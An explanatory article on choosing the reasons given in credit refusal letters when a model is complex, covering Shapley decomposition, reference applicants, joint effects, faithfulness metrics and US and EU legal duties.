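Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose reasons when a model is too complicated to read. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe these steps:

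1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Group closely related features into factors, such as several measures of overdue debt.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
4. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

They preferred this to LIME because a formula fitted close to the refused applicant may be wrong for a distant approved one. The procedure needs 2^K model runs for K factors, so ten separate features take 1,024 runs and five groups of features take 32.

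They tried it on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, with a neural network that estimated the chance of default and refused anyone above 25%. They also constrained the network so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the estimated risk. The constraint didn't reduce accuracy on test data, and it prevents a letter from citing as a reason for refusal something that should have helped the applicant.

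The first refused applicant had an estimated default risk of 29.4%. Her two reasons for refusal would be credit age (the time since she first had a credit product), which accounted for 59% of the difference from the reference applicant, and recent credit inquiries, which accounted for 36%.

The second applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, shows why grouping matters. The shares are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default:

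| Feature | Share when separate | Share when grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts overdue in the last 12 months | 1.850 | 4.476 for all three overdue measures |
| Total amount overdue | 1.712 | (included above) |
| Accounts overdue in the last 6 months | 0.984 | (included above) |
| Credit age | 1.565 | 1.785 |

Without grouping, a letter limited to two reasons would list overdue accounts and the overdue amount, which are nearly the same reason. With grouping, it would list overdue debt and credit age. Grouping also increases credit age's share, even though credit age isn't in a group.

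Grouping also avoids creating some impossible applicants. A credit card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit, so replacing only one of the three would create a record that nobody could have. But a group can be too broad to give as a reason in a letter. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large share for card use doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit. The law requires specific reasons but leaves open how broad a factor can be.

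### How close should the reference applicant be?

In their example, Nair and colleagues built the reference applicant from the 75th percentile of each feature. This imaginary applicant had a default risk of 1.6%, far below the 25% cut-off.

The first refused applicant missed that cut-off by about 0.22 in log-odds, but the procedure divided up a difference of 3.24. About 93% of what it explained was therefore the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one, although she had asked why the bank refused her.

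Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation supports this, because it compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The purpose of the letter does too, since it should show her where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, so their criticism applies to the example and not to the formula.

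The choice can change the reason completely. Suppose the first bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.7, including the applicant with all three problems. Compared with someone who has none, her shares are again 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, so the main reason is missed payments or high debt. But the people who only just pass score 0.6. They have a long job history, along with missed payments, high debt or both. Compared with any of them, her shares are 0, 0 and 0.30, so the only reason is her short job history. This reason is more useful to her, because a longer job history alone would get her approved.

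"Close to the cut-off" still leaves some freedom in choosing the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available card credit. Delinquency was the main reason when they compared her with a broad sample of people who had only just passed. They then kept the model and the applicant the same but compared her with people who had only just passed and whose delinquency histories were more like hers. These people used 27% of their credit on average, and card use became the main reason.

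### Two lawful methods, two different reasons

The second example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with all applicants. The regulator accepts either method, and any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of them.

The second bank, which simply adds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three problems to a starting score of 0.1, shows how far apart the two can be. If it refuses everyone above 0.5, the people who only just pass score 0.4, so each has either missed payments or high debt and nothing else. Suppose 40% of them have missed payments and 60% have high debt. Among all applicants, suppose 20% have missed payments, 30% have high debt and 60% have a short job history. For an applicant with all three problems, the comparison is:

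| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 | **0.24** |
| High debt | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Short job history | 0.20 | 0 | **0.20** | 0.12 | 0.08 |

One method gives a short job history as her main reason, and the other gives missed payments. Both are acceptable, and the model is so simple that the disagreement can't come from a bad approximation. Even if a faithfulness metric scored one reason higher, there would be no legal basis for rejecting the other.

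The example methods also assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. The first bank's model has no separate points for missed payments, because their effect depends on the applicant's debt. Someone has to decide how to divide a joint effect before either method can work, and the official interpretation doesn't specify how.

### When factors act together

Shapley values split the joint effect of two factors equally between them. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can hide the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when an applicant has both. Delinquency raises them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

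The credit history and the card use each get a share of 2, so a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries instead. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If her credit file recorded the card use incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail at the first bank. Either missed payments or high debt is enough for the full penalty there, so changing only one has no effect and the letter would name neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to rank joint effects. A bank that uses Shapley values needs to explain why a factor's share of the difference should decide whether the applicant hears about it.

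### A letter with room for one reason

Suppose the first bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, and its software prints only one reason. Everyone it approves scores 0.1. Missed payments and high debt tie at 0.30 if the comparison is with an approved applicant who has none of the three problems, and at 0.40 if it is with one who has a short job history. The bank has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever factor comes first in the spreadsheet.

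If the letter names only missed payments, the applicant may spend a year catching up and then apply again. She will still score 0.9, because her debt alone brings the same penalty. If the letter also names her debt, and she deals with both problems, she will score 0.1 and get the loan.

The bank set the one-reason limit itself. Under the official interpretation, it can't leave out a principal reason, and two factors with equal shares are equally strong candidates. The safest reading is that the bank has to name both. It is less clear whether job history, with a share of 0.20, is also a principal reason, since the regulator sets no minimum share.

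### A test that the procedure can't fail

The Wells Fargo procedure was designed to choose reasons, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it also contains a hidden faithfulness metric, a version of faithfulness correlation. The metric replaces groups of factors and measures how far the refusal score falls for each group. It then correlates these falls with the share of the letter's reasons that belong to each group, whereas standard faithfulness correlation uses the group's total attribution.

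Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among letters with the same number of reasons, the procedure always picks the one with the highest score on this metric. With three factors there are six groups to replace, all with equal weight. The first bank's possible letters score as follows, compared with an approved applicant who has none of the problems:

| Reasons in the letter | Score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | **0.31** |
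| High debt | **0.31** |
| Short job history | 0.06 |
| Missed payments and high debt | **0.54** |
| Missed payments and short job history | 0.32 |
| High debt and short job history | 0.32 |

The metric can't break the tie, because it measures the same thing the procedure maximises. For the same reason, a bank that used this metric to check its letters would learn only whether its software had made an arithmetic mistake, not whether the bank had chosen a suitable reference applicant or treated joint effects sensibly.

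The table also shows that a legal pass mark would be hard to set. The best possible letter with one reason scores 0.31 out of 1, and a pass mark of 0.6 would fail every letter in the table, including the one that names both problems the applicant needs to fix. Scores aren't comparable between letters of different lengths.

An auditor could instead test the letter with a metric from outside the procedure, such as comprehensiveness. With the same reference applicant, comprehensiveness would also favour a two-reason letter that names missed payments and high debt. But it gives a letter that names only missed payments a score of 0, while the procedure ranks that letter joint first. The auditor would need a legal argument for preferring one result, and the official interpretation doesn't provide one.

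### Is anyone using these scores?

There is little sign that US regulators use faithfulness scores to judge refusal letters. The official interpretation contains no metric or threshold, and the CFPB has withdrawn the circular that told lenders to validate their explanations.

The closest thing to an official test is the rule that a bank's results must be substantially similar to those of an example method. An auditor could apply that rule by producing reasons with both example methods and counting how often the reasons in the bank's letters match either set. This would be straightforward for a scorecard. For a model with joint effects, she would first have to decide how to give each factor its own points. She would also have to decide how much agreement counts as "substantially similar".

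Companies sell software for choosing reasons, and Wells Fargo applied for a patent on its procedure. Shanklin and colleagues chose to study that procedure partly because less is public about how other proposed tools work, including those from Upstart, Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI. In 2023, FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to publish tests of such tools, using different criteria for judging the reasons. Independent tests are more useful to an auditor than a vendor's own score, but they don't show that a regulator would accept either kind of evidence.

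### The European duties

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision that relied on such a system can ask that organisation for an explanation if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on her and, in her view, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

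A feature attribution could supply part of the second explanation by showing which facts raised the applicant's score. The system's role also includes whether a loan officer considered the score carefully or simply followed it, and an attribution can't show that. Neither article names a faithfulness metric or sets a minimum score for one.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Anyone relying on either article should check the dates in the current text of the Act.

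Seth and Sankarapu argue that companies will struggle to show that they comply with the Act unless the field agrees on standard metrics. Their paper and the one by Dembinsky and colleagues both treat accepted standards as still to come. But neither paper surveys ISO or European technical standards, so they are only weak evidence that no such standard specifies a metric.

A technical standard for credit decisions that only named a method would not be enough to settle a dispute over a refusal. The US example methods produce different reasons for the same applicant because they compare her with different people, so the standard would also need to specify the reference applicants.
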